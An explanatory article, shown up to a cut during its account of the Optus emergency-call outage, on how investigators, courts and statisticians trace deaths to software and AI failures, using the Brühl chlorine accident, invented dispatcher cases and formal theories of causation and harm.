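# Tracing mass deaths to AI systems through outages, crashes, withdrawn services and delayed aid

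## How can a software decision lead to deaths far from the software?

Computer systems connect emergency calls, store hospital records, approve benefits and help to fly aircraft. When one of them fails or makes a bad decision, people may die hours or months later, far from the machines it runs on and in places its makers know nothing about. Tracing such deaths means working out whether the software contributed, how, and to how many of them. Coroners, crash investigators, statisticians, courts and forecasters all do some version of this work, and they can reach different answers about the same event. Interest in the subject has grown as companies and governments hand more decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), which roughly means software that learned its behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Most of the well-documented cases, however, involve ordinary software.

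An accident at a German hotel in November 2026 is a useful first example because it was small and nearly every step in it is visible.

### The chlorine accident at Phantasialand

On Friday 13 November 2026, far too much chlorine went into the pool of the Hotel Ling Bao, which belongs to the Phantasialand theme park in Brühl, near Cologne. The hotel's automatic dosing system had a fault, according to the German public broadcaster WDR, whose account Sharma (2026) relayed in *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage...*. A safety system detected the problem and emailed an alarm, but Microsoft's Outlook and Exchange Online services were down around the world and the staff never received it. The alarm was sent only by email, according to Marschner (2026), in *15 Verletzte nach Microsoft-Störung im Phantasialand*. Nobody knew anything was wrong until guests had trouble breathing.

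The fire brigade got the call at about 4 pm, according to Express' *Großeinsatz in Brühl* (2026), and around 40 responders went to the hotel. Fifteen people needed triage (sorting patients by urgency), most of them for irritated airways. Four went to hospital. One had moderate injuries and the others minor ones, according to Jæger's *Chok i forlystelsespark* (2026). Firefighters closed the pool, which later reopened with fresh water. Nobody died, and there is no sign that an AI system played any part.

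*Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, traced the outage to a software change that the company began rolling out in July. The change contained a defect that caused no trouble for more than three months. On 12 November, when traffic was heavier and server capacity was reduced, the defect caused servers in a key network gateway to stop responding, with more than 80 per cent of them unresponsive at the worst point. Microsoft's laboratory tests had missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and focused on less powerful machines, while the problem was worse on newer machines with more processing cores.

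A *causal chain* is a series of events in which each helps bring about the next. The steps between the software and the harm are *intermediate events*, and in Brühl the most important was the loss of the email. Two series of events, one starting in Microsoft's network and the other in the hotel's dosing equipment, met at that email, which nobody received. The table lists each step and what removing it would have changed.

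| Step | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|
| From July, Microsoft rolls out a software change with a hidden defect | No outage of this kind in November, and the hotel's email gets through |
| On 12 November, traffic is heavier and server capacity lower | The defect stays dormant, as it had for over three months |
| Gateway servers stop responding and Outlook fails | The email arrives, and the outcome depends on who reads it and when |
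| The hotel's alarm goes out by email and by no other means | A siren or a phone call reaches the staff in spite of the outage |
| The dosing system puts too much chlorine in the pool | Nobody gets hurt, and the outage costs the hotel only some correspondence |
| Guests use the pool before anyone notices the excess | The hotel has a pool of bad water and no injured guests |

Each entry in the right-hand column is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened if one event in the chain had been different. The simplest way to use counterfactuals is the *but-for test*, under which an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The dosing fault passes easily, because if the water had been normal, there would have been nothing to warn anyone about.

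Whether the outage caused the injuries is less clear than the headlines suggested. It did so only if somebody would otherwise have read the email and cleared the pool in time. Neither Sharma nor Marschner says when the alarm was sent or when the injured guests entered the water. A working Outlook would probably have spared them if the email was sent two hours before they entered, but perhaps not if it was sent two minutes before. Phantasialand told WDR that the warnings never arrived because of the outage. This is good evidence that the messages were lost, though the park has an interest in the answer, but it doesn't show what the staff would have done with them.

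Another counterfactual, which got less attention, is that someone at the hotel could have tested the pool water by hand if they had realised that the pool alarm depended on Outlook. The outage began on Thursday evening, German time, and the fire brigade's call came on Friday afternoon, so email had been unreliable for most of a day. It is unclear whether anyone did realise it, and people often learn what a system depends on only when it stops working.

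Several press accounts still focused on one link in the causal chain. Rundschau Online's *Warnung per Mail* (2026) named the Outlook fault in its headline as the reason for the 15 injuries. Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned*, called the poisoning a "direct result" of the outage, a few lines before noting that no Microsoft service controlled the dosing. The outage contributed indirectly, by removing a protection against the chlorine that hurt the guests. Some coverage of the outage itself also focused on one cause. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, led with the bug, while Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) gave three contributing factors.

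The but-for test does not help much in choosing among these events, because so many of them pass it. If the outage passes, then the July change and the heavier traffic do too, and so probably does someone's decision to send a safety alarm by email alone. One could go further back, to the machines in Microsoft's test laboratories. Courts and philosophers have developed finer tests for deciding which of these events should count as a cause.

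### Three separate questions

People who ask whether software "caused" an accident may want to know whether the software contributed to the harm, how many people were harmed because of it, or whether the software's part in the accident was a decision by an AI system. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for the others.

The outage probably contributed to the harm at Brühl, subject to the doubt about timing already described. Fifteen people needed triage after the accident. The number hurt *because of the outage* is fifteen minus however many would have been hurt anyway, which depends on what we imagine in the outage's place. This alternative is the *comparator*, which could be a working version of the software, a different system, or a person doing the same job.

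One way to estimate the outage's harm is to compare what happened in Brühl with what might have happened if the pool had an on-site alarm that did not depend on Outlook. The outdoor pool in Kevelaer, Germany, has an alarm in its technical room that goes off automatically when the chlorine concentration gets too high. When a valve leaked there, the alarm led to an evacuation, according to Stadt Kevelaer's *Alarm at the outdoor pool on Monday morning*. But prompt evacuation does not always keep everyone out of hospital. At a pool in Leobersdorf, Austria, staff had finished evacuating before the emergency services arrived, and nine people, three of them employees, still went to hospital for evaluation, according to VOL.AT's *Chlorine Gas Alarm*. Neither case is a close match, since responders there found small amounts of chlorine in technical rooms, while the problem in Brühl was in the bathing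 water. Still, they suggest that a working warning might have lowered Brühl's count of fifteen. Any estimate of the harm due to the outage should be a range, and nothing published so far would make that range narrow.

The answer also changes with what the system is compared to. Compared with an attendant who tests the water every few hours, the automatic system might perform worse on Friday 13 November but better over ten years, if it corrects errors that the attendant would have missed. The ten-year comparison helps a buyer decide whether to install such a system, while an investigator asking why these guests were hurt needs the comparison for 13 November.

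Sharma reported that Microsoft described the outage as a technical issue unrelated to "cyber or AI / agents" (agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). That statement covers only Microsoft's part in the events. Accounts of the hotel's part mention an automatic dosing system, which can work without AI, using only a sensor, a target level and a pump.

The same chain of events could easily have involved AI, though. An AI coding tool might have written the July change, an AI agent might have made the network adjustment that exposed it, or an AI filter might have sorted the alarm into a junk folder. The chlorine exposure and the count of fifteen would be the same in each case, but AI's involvement would affect whether the accident belongs in a tally of harms from AI. An investigator could therefore be certain that software contributed to a death and still not know whether AI did.

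### Malfunctions, design and human judgment

The word "decision" covers several things that software can contribute, as variations on the pool example show. If the chlorine sensor breaks and reads zero, the pump keeps running, which is a malfunction because the makers did not intend it. If every part works but the makers set the alarm threshold too high to spare the staff false alarms, the system is working as designed when it gives no warning of harmful water. Software can also supply information for a human decision, as when the alarm shows chlorine a little above normal and a manager reads it but keeps the pool open until evening.

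In the real accident, the dosing fault and the collapse of the gateway servers were malfunctions. The email-only alarm, however, seems to have worked as it was set up to, so no repair would have made it safer during an outage.

Investigators need different evidence for malfunctions, harmful decisions made by design, and human decisions based on software output. A malfunction tends to leave error records and a later fix that engineers can identify. When software causes harm while working as designed, its records look normal, so the useful evidence is in the documents and meetings in which people chose the threshold. For a human decision, such as a manager keeping a pool open after seeing a software reading, investigators must also establish what the person would have done with a different reading, or none. If the manager would have kept the pool open anyway, the software's output fails the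 but-for test, even if it was badly wrong.

AI makes it harder to tell malfunction from design. Developers choose the training data and the goal and test the result, but nobody writes down the full rule the finished system follows. A harmful output may come from neither a faulty component nor a choice anyone made. Ordinary software can surprise its makers too, as the July defect did, but engineers could at least find the change that contained that defect.

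### Four routes to death

Nobody died in Brühl, but the accident resembles a common way that software failures kill people. In an outage, people lose the records, messages or alarms they relied on to control some other danger. A hospital that cannot look up a patient's allergies is in the same position as the hotel.

Software can cause a vehicle or aircraft crash by steering badly or by misleading the people at the controls. The deaths follow soon after the error, often within minutes or seconds, and the wreckage and recorders give investigators a lot of evidence.

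Withdrawing a service causes deaths much more slowly. Software stops or refuses a benefit, a treatment or insurance cover, and the person dies of illness, deprivation or suicide weeks or months later, after many other things have happened to them.

Delayed aid means help arrives too late to save someone whose condition was getting worse by the minute. A misrouted emergency call or a queue can cause the delay.

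These routes can overlap, because an outage can delay aid or withdraw a service. The November outage also slowed emergency work in Britain. The GMB union said, in a statement relayed by Sharma, that National Health Service staff taking emergency calls could not pass on patient details in the usual way and that a large backlog built up. Immigration New Zealand stopped processing all visa applications, though losing that service for a day is less dangerous.

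### One named death, or a total

Sharma mentions no death from the British backlog. Finding out whether it caused one is much harder than tracing a death to chlorine in the lungs, because the harm is less distinctive.

No hotel guests would be expected to need treatment for chlorine on a normal Friday, so all fifteen cases could be attributed to the incident. But some people who call an ambulance die every day, with or without an outage. One way to trace a death to the outage is to reconstruct the case of a single patient who died during the backlog: when the call came in, when the crew would normally have arrived, when it did arrive, and whether a doctor thinks the difference mattered. If the evidence is strong enough, it links a named person's death to the software.

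The other way is to count. The *baseline* is the number of deaths to expect in the same period without the event under study, and *excess deaths* are the observed deaths minus the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region normally has 200 deaths a week and has 230 in the week of an outage:

excess deaths = 230 − 200 = 30

That total doesn't show which 30 of the 230 people would otherwise have lived. It also doesn't show that the outage was responsible, because a heatwave in the same week would raise the count too, and weekly numbers vary by chance. If deaths are independent of one another, the typical chance variation around 200 is about the square root of 200, or 14. An excess of 30 is roughly twice that, which is suggestive but well short of proof.

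Investigations of individual deaths and comparisons of death counts can each find deaths that the other misses. If one patient dies because an ambulance came forty minutes late, the weekly count rises from 200 to 201, a change no statistician could detect, but the call log and post-mortem might show that the delay caused the death. Counts can be more useful when a failure adds a small risk for a great many people. Within about an hour of the Outlook failure, people in 74 countries and territories had reported problems, according to Spiker, so a single defect can reach very large populations. A failure that raised the risk of death by one in a million for each of 50 million people would be expected to kill about 50 of them. Those deaths would be scattered across hospitals and homes, and a doctor looking at any one of them might find nothing unusual.

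## When does an early event in a chain count as a cause of a death?

At Brühl, so many events passed the but-for test that it gave little help in choosing among them. The test can also have the opposite problem when several things fail at once and somebody dies, but none of the failures passes, as in the following invented case.

An AI system answers emergency calls in a small town and passes each one to the ambulance station. One night the main line to the station is out for repairs, so every message goes over a backup line. A man having a heart attack calls for help, and the AI drops his call. The backup line is also down, though nobody has noticed. No ambulance comes, and he dies. Assume that an ambulance would have saved him and that he had no other way to get help.

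| AI dispatcher | Backup line | Caller |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call | Working | Lives |
| Drops the call | Working | Dies |
| Keeps the call | Down | Dies |
| Drops the call | Down | Dies |

If the AI had kept the call, the dead line would still have stopped its message, and if only the line had been working, there would have been no message to send. He would have died either way, so neither fault is a but-for cause of his death. The AI's maker and the telephone company can each truthfully tell his family that its own fault made no difference. This is called *overdetermination*, which means that two or more events were each enough to cause the death, so removing one would not have prevented it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of several arsonists in one forest, where any single match would have started the fire.

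Whether each fault is a but-for cause depends on how the equipment is connected, so an investigator needs to know that as well as whether both faults occurred. Suppose instead that the backup line picked up any call the AI dropped and sent it to a human dispatcher. If both failed and the man died, fixing either one would have saved him, so each fault would be a but-for cause. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2015) draws the same contrast in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, between a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could start alone and one that needs both.

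### The NESS test

Lawyers have a well-known solution to this problem, the *NESS test*. Under this test, an event is a cause if it was a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**et of conditions that was **s**ufficient for the outcome. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, the American law professor Richard Wright proposed it in 1985, building on a nearly identical test by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

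Under this test, the dropped call is a cause of the man's death. The heart attack, the lack of other help and the dropped call together guarantee that he dies, whether or not the telephone line works. The heart attack and the lack of other help alone do not guarantee it. The same reasoning, with the dead line in place of the dropped call, makes the dead line a cause too.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars thought Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. But a simple form of the test has trouble with long chains, as the philosopher Sander Beckers points out in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023). He criticizes a version by Braham and van Hees, who model people's choices as fixing the outcome directly, with nothing in between. The trouble appears when the dispatcher case includes an intermediate event, such as the station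 receiving no message. The man dies if the station has no message, whatever the AI did, and he would live if a message somehow reached the station, even though the AI dropped his call. Any sufficient set therefore has to include the missing message, which is sufficient by itself, so the dropped call is never a necessary element. Only the last link in the chain counts as a cause, which makes the test useless for software that causes deaths through several intermediate events.

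Wright's own version avoids this by testing each link in the chain separately. The dropped call is a NESS cause of the missing message, which is a NESS cause of the death. Beckers thinks this approach counts too many things as causes. Suppose the AI had handled the call correctly and sent the message, but the dead line had then blocked it. The line could not have blocked the message if the AI hadn't sent it, so sending it was a necessary element in the blocking, and the blocking led to the death. Wright's version would therefore count the AI's correct work as a cause of the man's death.

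Beckers's repair, the *counterfactual NESS* test, also requires some alternative to the event that would not have led to the outcome by the same route or by part of it. The alternative to keeping the call was dropping it, which would also have killed the man, by a shorter version of the same route, so keeping the call is not a cause.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Computer scientists took a different approach. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a case as a set of variables and equations, and then define causes in terms of what happens when someone changes the variables by hand. There are three versions of the definition, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. In the latest, an event (or a group of events) is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

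1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the event would have prevented the outcome, if we may hold some of the other variables at the values they actually had.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The third condition is there to stop "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire.

For the dispatcher, let A = 1 if the AI drops the call, L = 1 if the line is down and D = 1 if the man dies. Either fault is enough, so the equation is

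D = max(A, L)

On the night in question A, L and D all equal 1, which satisfies condition 1. The dropped call alone fails condition 2. Setting A to 0 gives D = max(0, 1) = 1, so he still dies, and holding L, the only other variable, fixed at its actual value of 1 doesn't change that. The dead line alone fails for the same reason. Setting both A and L to 0 gives D = max(0, 0) = 0, and he lives. The pair therefore meets condition 2, and it meets condition 3 because neither fault meets condition 2 alone. The two faults together are the cause of death, and each is *part of a cause*. Halpern says that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

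The two older versions are more permissive because they let the investigator set other variables, within limits, to values they did not have. One can suppose that the line worked and find that the outcome then depends on the dropped call, so each fault is a separate cause under these versions. With a true backup, where D = min(A, L), each fault is a separate cause under all three versions, because each passes the but-for test and anything that passes it is a cause under every version. The results for the two wirings differ only under the 2015 version.

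Engineers may be able to get much of this from documents they already have. A *fault tree* is a diagram that breaks a system's failure down into combinations of component failures, and a *minimal cut set* is a combination just sufficient to bring the system down. The dispatcher example has two minimal cut sets, one containing the dropped call and the other the dead line, while the true backup has a single set containing both failures. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, prove that under the two older versions, if every failure in a minimal cut set happened, each of them is an actual cause. An investigator can therefore use a safety analysis done before an accident to list causes afterwards, provided the fault tree was right.

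The reasons for accepting these particular conditions are open to question. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), also by Beckers, criticizes the 2005 revision for relying on examples the previous version got wrong, without a principled argument. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and settles for showing that his is useful.

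The 2015 version still seems to get some examples wrong. One can be adapted from Beckers's example about guns and a prisoner. A town buys a new AI dispatcher with a fatal defect but never switches it on. The old system stays in service and drops a call, and the caller dies. He would have lived if the new system had been both sound and switched on, but neither change alone would have saved him. Under the 2015 version, the defect is therefore part of a cause of his death, even though the new system never ran. Most people would find that hard to accept, and under counterfactual NESS the defect is not a cause.

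### Degrees of responsibility

Listing two faults as causes leaves open how much each one mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

An event's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event becomes decisive. An event that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the winner's six voters has a responsibility of 1.

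In the case of the dropped call, the AI's behaviour would have been decisive if the line had been working. That is one change, so k = 1 and the AI's behaviour scores 1/2, as does the line fault. With a true backup, k = 0 and each fault scores 1. The two scores add up to 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they are not shares, and it would be a mistake to use them to divide a death toll. The scores also shrink as more things go wrong. If the town's only ambulance had also had a flat battery that night, all three faults would score 1/3, and it seems odd that a flat battery should make a software company less responsible.

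Counting changes also gives every change the same weight, however large it is. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) applies the idea to machines under software control and weights each change by how far it departs from what happened.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the members of a group playing a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted those judgments better than a simple counterfactual model or a model that scored players by how far off their counts were. This makes it useful for predicting what a jury will say, though juries can be wrong.

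### When one failure pre-empts another

The two faults may not have equal standing as causes. The AI dropped the call before there was any message to send, so the dead line never blocked anything. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes *pre-emption* as a pattern in which two routes could each have produced the outcome, but something prevents one of them, so only the other operates. In the textbook example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, yet nearly everyone says that Suzy broke it and Billy did not.

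To express this for the dispatcher, add a variable B, which equals 1 if the line actually blocks a message. That requires a dead line and an AI that has kept the call. The man dies if the AI drops the call or the line blocks the message:

D = max(A, B)

On the night, A = 1 and B = 0. If we hold B at its actual value of 0 and change A to 0, D becomes 0. The dropped call now meets the 2015 definition by itself, but the dead line doesn't, because the man dies whenever A = 1, whatever the line does. Adding one variable to the model has shifted the whole cause onto the AI, although the facts are the same.

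Halpern regards this kind of sensitivity to the model as a feature, since someone who includes the mechanism in the model presumably cares about it. But the calculation requires us to imagine a message getting through a dead line. Chockler and Halpern notice the same oddity in the bottle example, where we have to imagine Billy's perfectly accurate throw missing. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if such worlds are admissible and 1/2 if they are not. The dropped call's score varies in the same way. Experts for the two companies could each present a correct calculation in court and still disagree, so a good report would set out both models and give reasons for preferring one.

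*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) offers a simpler way to check a suspected case of pre-emption. It modifies the but-for test by removing the suspected cause together with everything it pre-empted. Without both the dropped call and the dead line it pre-empted, the man would have lived.

### Alerts that nobody sent

Dropping a call is also an omission, because the AI sent no alert. In the equations, an omission is an event like any other. Caltais and colleagues use the example of the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, an underwater camera that shows fish waiting at a lock. Either the public or the lock operator can raise the alert. If nobody does, the lock stays shut, and the public's silence and the operator's silence are both but-for causes. The problem is that an enormous number of people failed to ring that bell, just as every neighbour with a car failed to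 drive the heart-attack victim to hospital.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, describe four views on whether omissions are causes, using the example of a neighbour who doesn't water someone's flowers in hot weather. Some philosophers hold that omissions are never causes, others that they are genuine causes, and others that they are causes of a secondary kind. On the fourth view, the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock can reproduce all four views by ranking imagined worlds according to how normal they are, and counting something as a cause only if the world without it is at least as normal as the real one. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen.

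The fourth view suits software best. Passing on calls is a dispatcher's job but not a passer-by's, so a dispatcher that passes them on is more normal than one that doesn't. The missing alarm at Brühl matters for the same reason, because an alarm is supposed to warn people. An AI system has no complete written rule to check its behaviour against, so investigators may have to judge it by what its maker promised or what a competent human would have done.

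People seem to judge causes by who broke the rules. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser that Halpern and Hitchcock describe, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and later she has none left to take a message. Only the assistants are allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to +3, people rated the statement that the professor caused the problem at 2.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant at −1.2. When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the study on a seven-point scale, the ratings were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant, a smaller but still significant gap. If an investigator finds that a company broke a safety rule, the breach will probably look more causal than it is according to the equations.

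Omissions can also overdetermine a death, and Wright (2001) treats such cases separately. The invented case is arguably one of them, since the AI did not send a message and the line was unavailable to carry one.

### Chains that do not carry through

When each event in a chain causes the next, the first event usually, but not always, counts as a cause of the last. For example, if an outage caused a backlog, the backlog caused a delay and the delay caused a death, we can usually conclude that the outage caused the death. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) repeats a standard counterexample, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who dodges and survives. The boulder caused the dodge and the dodge caused the survival, but nobody thinks the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

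The same can happen with a death. Suppose navigation software sends an ambulance over the northern bridge instead of the southern one. A fallen tree on the northern bridge stops the crew, and the patient dies. The choice of bridge caused the crew to meet the tree, and meeting it caused the death, since the crew would have arrived in time without the tree. But another fallen tree was blocking the southern bridge, so the choice of bridge made no difference to whether the patient died.

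This is uncomfortably close to pre-emption, where an event counts as a cause even though something else would otherwise have done the same damage. Halpern discusses an equivalent case of a train and a railway switch. If both tracks are blocked and the model records whether each one is, flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's failure to arrive. If both tracks are clear and the model records which one the train took, flipping the switch counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern has to exclude that result by arguing that a train staying off the left-hand track when the switch is set to the left is too abnormal to consider, but a message travelling down a dead line is arguably just as abnormal.

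According to *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), causation carries through a chain if the early event can affect the final outcome only through the intermediate event, at least on the paper's own variant of the definition. The choice of bridge fails this condition because it could delay the ambulance in two ways. So before blaming an outage for a death at the far end of a chain, an investigator should check whether the outage also changed the patient's chances in some other way. For instance, it might have made a hospital cancel the operation that would have killed her.

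Even when each event in a chain depends on the one before, people are less willing to call the early events causes. The philosopher David Lewis imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation that wins one candidate a job. Other candidates then move to different universities, and one of them meets a spouse there and has a child, who later dies. Lewis accepted that the letter was a cause of the death, but called it a highly sensitive one. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that a cause is weaker when it needs more unusual circumstances to produce the outcome, not when it is further from the outcome or separated from it by more links. By that standard, a software defect that takes down a whole region's emergency number is a strong cause of deaths several steps later, because people call about heart attacks every day.

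### The choice of comparator

All the but-for answers about the dropped call assumed that the alternative was the same AI working properly. Other comparators give other answers.

| In place of the AI that dropped the call | What happens | Is the AI's use or failure a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| The same AI, working properly | The message goes into the dead line and the man dies | No |
| A human who sends the message and does no more | The same | No |
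| A human who notices the station's silence and radios the crew | The ambulance comes and the man lives | Yes |
| No emergency service | Nobody comes and the man dies | No |

Research on AI that assists people often compares the outcome with what a person would have achieved alone. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) consider systems that pass difficult cases to a person. They call a bad outcome "avoidable" if a human working alone would have prevented it and "inevitable" if not. If the AI never asked for help, they hold it and the designer of its hand-over mechanism responsible even for an inevitable outcome, because in their view a responsible system should have asked, although asking would not have changed the outcome. Responsibility in this sense does not require causation, so anyone counting deaths should keep the two separate.

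Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build the comparator into the definition of harm. They compare how well off a person is with how well off the person would have been under a chosen *default action*, and count only the shortfalls:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U measures how well off the person is, say 1 for alive and 0 for dead. The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. If 1,000 patients get either treatment, about 200 die. But everyone who dies after the 60 per cent treatment would have died without it, so its harm is 0. The 80 per cent treatment kills about 100 people who would have recovered without treatment, so its harm is 0.1 per patient.

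An AI dispatcher could do harm in this way. If it saves 100 callers whom human dispatchers would have lost, and loses 100 whom they would have saved, the number of deaths stays the same. Nobody can detect this harm from outcome statistics alone, because nobody can observe the same caller under both systems. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, ordinary data can still be used to put bounds on such harm.

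Richens and colleagues also use the default to handle omissions. A doctor who ought to treat a patient and doesn't has done harm, because the default is treatment, whereas a bystander who does nothing has failed to help, because the default is doing nothing.

They deal with pre-emption by separating the paths through which an action works. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have, the *total harm* is nil, since Bob would have lost them anyway. The *direct harm*, which leaves out Alice's effect on Eve, is the loss of the clubs. *Indirect harm* is harm that runs through an intermediate event. By the same reasoning, the dropped call did no total harm compared with a working AI, but its direct harm was one death. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the same technique within the Halpern–Pearl definition, isolating the effect along one path by holding everything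 off that path at its actual value.

It is hard to decide which harm to report. Richens and colleagues describe two cases that have the same equations. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to keep Eve from torturing him to death. Most people say that Alice harmed Bob in the theft but not in the shooting. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no single answer to whether she harmed him, and they leave the choice of default and path to whoever is asking.

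In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) wanted one definition of harm for all cases. Roughly, they say an action harms someone if it is an actual cause of an outcome worse than a default level of wellbeing, and some alternative action would have caused a better outcome. They object that Richens and colleagues rely on but-for causation and turn to causal paths when that test fails, with no rule for when to do so.

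Richens and colleagues reply with the example of a drowning soldier. His officer doesn't attempt a rescue, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold the second sniper's inaction fixed, the officer's decision can count as an actual cause of the death, and so as a harm, although the soldier would have died either way. Both criticisms seem right. For a tally of deaths, total harm against a stated comparator is a safer measure than direct harm, because direct harm would include people whom no repair to the software could have saved.

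### Later human choices and foreseeability

Courts rarely rely on the equations alone. As Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* tried to work out from everyday causal judgments why the law treats only some necessary conditions as causes. One result is the doctrine of *intervening acts*, under which a person's later choice may prevent an earlier event from counting as a cause of the harm.

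Halpern and Hitchcock give an example, based on one from Hart and Honoré, in which Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's spill as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless but not if he acted out of malice, even though the fire depended on the spill just as much in both cases. Halpern and Hitchcock explain the difference by normality, since malice is more abnormal than negligence and so draws attention away from Anne. A very improbable event can also break the causal chain.

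Suppose that the AI dispatcher wrongly puts a dying man at the bottom of the queue, and a human supervisor has to approve the order. If she approves it without reading, her carelessness probably doesn't break the causal chain between the dispatcher's error and the death. If she reads it, sees that he is dying and leaves him there because of an old grudge, a court would probably treat the death as her doing. Most real supervisors would fall between these cases because they would glance at the screen and trust it, and the doctrine gives much less guidance there. The Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, a judge's critique of the common-sense approach, observes that hard causation cases reach the highest courts largely because people don't share a sense of the right result. In *March v Stramare*, a leading Australian case, two successive courts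 disagreed.

These cases depend largely on *foreseeability*. A later act is less likely to break the chain if the earlier party should have expected it. A company that sells an AI dispatcher to busy control rooms can expect tired staff to approve its rankings without reading them, so it will struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. It would have a better case if a supervisor had deliberately sabotaged the queue.

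Foreseeability also bears on blame, which is separate from causation. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their expected degree of responsibility, given what they knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The man with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what someone should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's well-documented side effect has no blame based on what he knew, but a lot based on what he should have looked up. By the second standard, a software maker would be judged on what it should have learned from its own test results and earlier complaints.

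Beckers argues that a person can be responsible for a death even if they knew the victim would die anyway. He considers a firing squad whose members each know that the others will shoot. None of them changes the victim's chances, so a test based only on those chances would hold nobody responsible, which he finds unacceptable. On his account, a person is also responsible if they passed up a chance to make it less likely that they *cause* the death, as long as taking that chance would not have made the death itself more likely. Suppose the dispatcher's maker knew the backup line was dead and put off fixing the AI, reasoning that callers would die regardless. The dead line would not excuse the maker, because it could have fixed the AI without putting any caller at greater risk.

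## How do investigators decide whether a person died because help came late?

The invented dispatcher case assumed that an ambulance would have saved the caller, but investigators of real deaths have to establish whether prompt help would have made the difference. They reconstruct the timeline, measure how much later help came than it should have, ask clinicians whether the patient would have survived without the delay, and apply a standard of proof to the answer. After an emergency-call outage in Australia in September 2025, the number of deaths linked to the failure fell from four to two before a coroner had ruled on any of them.

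### The Optus outage

Optus is Australia's second-largest telecommunications company (RNZ, 2025). Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, engineers preparing a software upgrade locked a gateway that carried its customers' calls to Triple Zero (000), the emergency number. The failure affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. Over almost 14 hours, 455 of the 605 attempts to call Triple Zero from the affected part of the network, about 75 per cent, did not connect. There is no sign that AI played any part in the failure.

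The Optus board commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former director of the national broadband company NBN. Michael West Media's *'Mistakes, gaps' during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reported that Schott found at least ten mistakes by Optus and its contractor Nokia. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, published a detailed account of the mistakes.

The upgrade was to a firewall, which filters the traffic passing through a network. Firewalls of this type don't normally need to be isolated from traffic during the work, and nobody had isolated the previous six, but an Optus engineer decided to isolate this one "to err on the side of caution". Isolating a firewall is safe if someone diverts its traffic first, but Optus's instructions to Nokia's operations centre in Chennai did not clearly include this step. Nokia's staff then chose a 2022 procedure that left out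 the diversion, although a newer procedure existed. Three reviewers did not notice the omission. Nokia also rated the job as having no impact, so it did not get a deeper engineering check.

Alerts began within minutes. Nokia attributed the first to the planned work. After the second, Optus asked whether the firewall job was responsible, but nobody investigated. Later checks showed the rate of failed calls rising, but the staff who ran the checks did not notice. Optus monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in a few states.

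Between 10:13 am and 2:11 pm, five customers told Optus that they couldn't reach Triple Zero. The operators followed a script about immediate danger and didn't pass on any of the reports. Optus tested the emergency number only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 pm, and access to Triple Zero returned a few minutes after 2:20 pm.

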